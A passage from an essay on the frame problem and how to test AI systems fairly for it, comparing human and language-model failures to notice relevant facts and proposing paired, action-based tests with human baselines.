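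The researchers had searched for changes that would fool the network, so the example doesn't show how often this happens by chance. Some of Seager's other evidence is out of date, such as the failure of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to solve x + 40000 = 100000. A language model trained on a broad range of text learns from people who write "green" and never write "grue" outside philosophy, so it acquires many of our categories along with the language. Fodor argued that the law of inertia works only with a sensible description of the world, which the law can't supply. These categories provide much of that description. An agent trained only on the pixels of one game has no comparable source of categories.

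### Is the frame problem just the problem of induction?

James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is a fair test of a system that learns. The problem of induction is to justify some inferences about the future over others, and Fetzer thought the frame problem was the special case in which those inferences are about what follows an action. Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, rejected this argument in a reply in the same volume.

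In an earlier exchange with Fodor, Hayes said that AI researchers were looking for a notation, not the content to express in it. He granted that philosophy offers no special justification for preferring green to grue, but thought that anyone building a reasoning machine has "plenty of pragmatic reasons" to do so. Seager objects that the engineer who has these reasons has already chosen the right categories and only needs to give them to the machine. This division of labour was reasonable when engineers wrote the categories in by hand, but it doesn't help with a network that forms its own.

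Dennett kept the problems apart because a robot could have perfectly accurate expectations and still not find the one it needs in time. Trained systems show both kinds of failure. The Boxing agent had learned a rule that fitted its data but was wrong about new cases, which is a failure of induction. The language models that recommended walking to the car wash could often work out that the car had to be there once somebody asked how it would get washed, so they had the information but hadn't used it. Fetzer's claim fits the first kind of failure but not the second. More varied training data would help the Boxing agent, whereas a model that already has the information needs to get better at using it.

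### People miss relevant facts too

Everyone would fail a test that required them to notice every relevant fact. Seager retells the story of a worker who was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour. It was too dark to see whether the water had risen high enough, so he lit a cigarette lighter to check, and the vapour exploded. He could have seen the danger without specialist knowledge or a long chain of reasoning. Seager thinks that when people overlook something relevant, it is often something obvious.

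Less dramatic failures are easy to measure. In the poll that Wunderlich reports, more than a quarter of people chose to walk to the car wash. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people accept an invalid argument more readily if they believe its conclusion. People also do better at a standard logic puzzle when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Language models are also more accurate when the content of a problem agrees with its logic, and they are less confident on the problems that take people longest.

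Since the 1980s, defenders of AI have used human error to answer the frame problem. They argue that people have limited time and memory, so it is reasonable for them to consider only some of the facts and accept occasional mistakes, and that a machine may do the same. Fodor replied that our limits explain why we must ignore some facts, but not how we choose sensibly which ones to ignore, which is the hard part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Fodor's reply and cites a 2013 paper by Sheldon Chow on the same issue.

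More recent work in psychology has the same gap. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes research that treats thinking as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. People seem to reason with a small model made for the task at hand instead of using everything they know. For example, someone planning a walk across a city might think about only five streets and a bridge. The research shows that small models can approximate much larger ones and that people behave as if they used small models, but it does little to explain how people arrive at the right one.

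The paper proposes that a mind builds the small model on demand, guided by patterns it has learned from language and from earlier models. This at least begins to answer Fodor, because it explains how past experience could determine what the model includes. It also suggests that the model is most likely to omit something important when a situation is unlike anything in that experience.

Fodor's reply is right as a demand on a theory of the mind, but it doesn't count against judging machines by human standards. Such a test compares which facts two agents treat as relevant, and neither has to explain how it decides. If a system overlooks relevant facts about as often as people do, and the consequences are no worse, the frame problem is no reason to rate it below them.

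### When a pass or a failure misleads

Millière and Buckner use a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A system can do well on a test without having that ability, or have it and still do badly.

A system can pass the test from memory. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table of possible exchanges. Language models don't work this way, since they produce a great deal of text that is not in their training data. But they do memorise some of that data, and the car wash question has been famous since February 2026, so a model trained after that may have learned the answer along with the question. A system can also pass by habit. Li and colleagues found that all ten models they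 tested on CORE-100 sometimes chose the action that fits a constraint even after the constraint had been removed, so some of their right answers may not have depended on the constraint.

A failure, on the other hand, does not show that the system lacks the knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that models that had noticed a trap but gone along with the impossible plan anyway nearly always answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact alone. Millière and Buckner describe a possible mechanism for such failures. Some language models contain a circuit (a part of the network that performs a particular calculation) that solves simple logical arguments on any subject. When an argument's conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override the circuit, and the model gives the wrong answer.

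The name given to an error may also mislead readers about its cause. Wu and Liu found that the mistakes language models make about sequences of actions match the frame, ramification and qualification problems. These categories are useful for describing the mistakes, but the match doesn't show that language models and logic-based planners fail for the same reason. A language model may have lost track of a sentence in a long prompt.

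### Passing such tests and adapting to new environments

If tests based on the frame problem measured a general ability to handle unforeseen situations, a system that passed them should also cope with new environments. No single study has tested this, so the table combines results from separate studies. A system "passes" if it does about as well as people on questions with hidden constraints, and "adapts" if it learns an unfamiliar environment about as efficiently as people do.

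| | Adapts to new environments | Does not adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes frame-problem tests** | No example yet. The models that score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 have no published results on CORE-100 or SaliTrap. | Claude Opus 4.6: balanced accuracy of 0.91 on CORE-100 (human raters 0.93), but 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. |
| **Fails frame-problem tests** | No example. DeepMind's AdA learns new XLand tasks by trial and error, but nobody can put a written question to it. | Claude Opus 4.6 again, if the test is SaliTrap, where it avoided about 45% of the traps. |

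The top right cell shows that a system can notice what matters in an everyday situation without being able to work out the rules of a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as good as the raters at noticing when an object had to be at the destination or was too heavy to carry, but it failed almost completely at games whose rules it had to discover. This makes sense because everyday knowledge is enough to answer the questions but helps little in the games. Some of the model's trouble with the games may also have come from the harness or from difficulty reading the grids.

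Claude Opus 4.6 appears in two cells because its result depends on which test counts as the frame problem. SaliTrap was built to be hard and has no human scores, so a score of 45% may not be a failure by human standards.

No one yet knows whether a system can adapt well and still miss hidden constraints. AdA suggests this is possible, since an agent can learn to experiment with objects without learning what a car wash is for. But AdA cannot take a frame-problem test, so it has not failed one. The obvious next step would be to give CORE-100 to the models that now do best on ARC-AGI-3.

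### What a fair test would need

The test material has to be absent from the system's training data, not just new to the public. The cleanest way to ensure this is to control the training. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models only on sentences whose subject and verb were side by side. The models still made the verb agree with its subject in new sentences where many words separated the two. The researchers knew that the training data contained no such sentences, so the models must have generalised. Nobody outside the large AI companies can control how those companies' models are trained, so outside testers have to invent facts that no text contains and rely on the model's first attempt.

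Each question needs to be paired with one that lacks the constraint and has the other answer. Linguists have long used this method. To test whether a model follows grammar or just the nearest noun, they compare the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Pairing also exposes a model that always takes the cautious option, because it will get the question without the constraint wrong.

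The tester should check separately whether the system knows the relevant fact, using a fresh conversation because asking about it before the test would reveal the constraint. Oka's library test had a similar weakness, because it told the models to sort the facts by relevance.

People should take the same test, with the same instructions and a comparable chance to learn the material. Their answers should not also be used to choose which questions to keep, as the raters' answers were for CORE-100.

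Finally, the test should require the system to act. If Dreyfus was right that much of human intelligence is skill, a written answer measures only part of it. Models in the SaliTrap experiments sometimes described the problem with a plan and then helped to carry it out. The test should also have a time limit, because R2D1 failed by taking too long, not by misjudging a fact.

Suppose an agent runs errands in a simulated town. On the first day it learns a hundred local facts, including that the ferry doesn't carry batteries. The next day, somebody asks it to take a lamp to a repair shop across the river before closing time. The ferry is quicker than the bridge, but the lamp runs on a battery. In the partner version, the lamp plugs into the wall and only the ferry arrives in time. Nobody mentions batteries in the request, and the agent has to make the journey, not just describe it.

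As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent is tested on 100 such pairs, each using a different fact. Fresh copies of the agent, with the same memory of the first day, correctly answer direct questions about 90 of the facts. On those 90 pairs, the agent acts correctly in both versions 63 times, or 70%. The other 27 are failures of relevance, because the agent knows the fact but still acts wrongly in one version. In 20 of them it takes the slow, cautious route both times, and in 7 it takes the quick one both times. The 10 facts it couldn't recall show a separate problem with learning or memory. If people who had spent the same first day in the town also went wrong on about 30% of the facts they remembered, the agent's 27 failures would be no worse than theirs.
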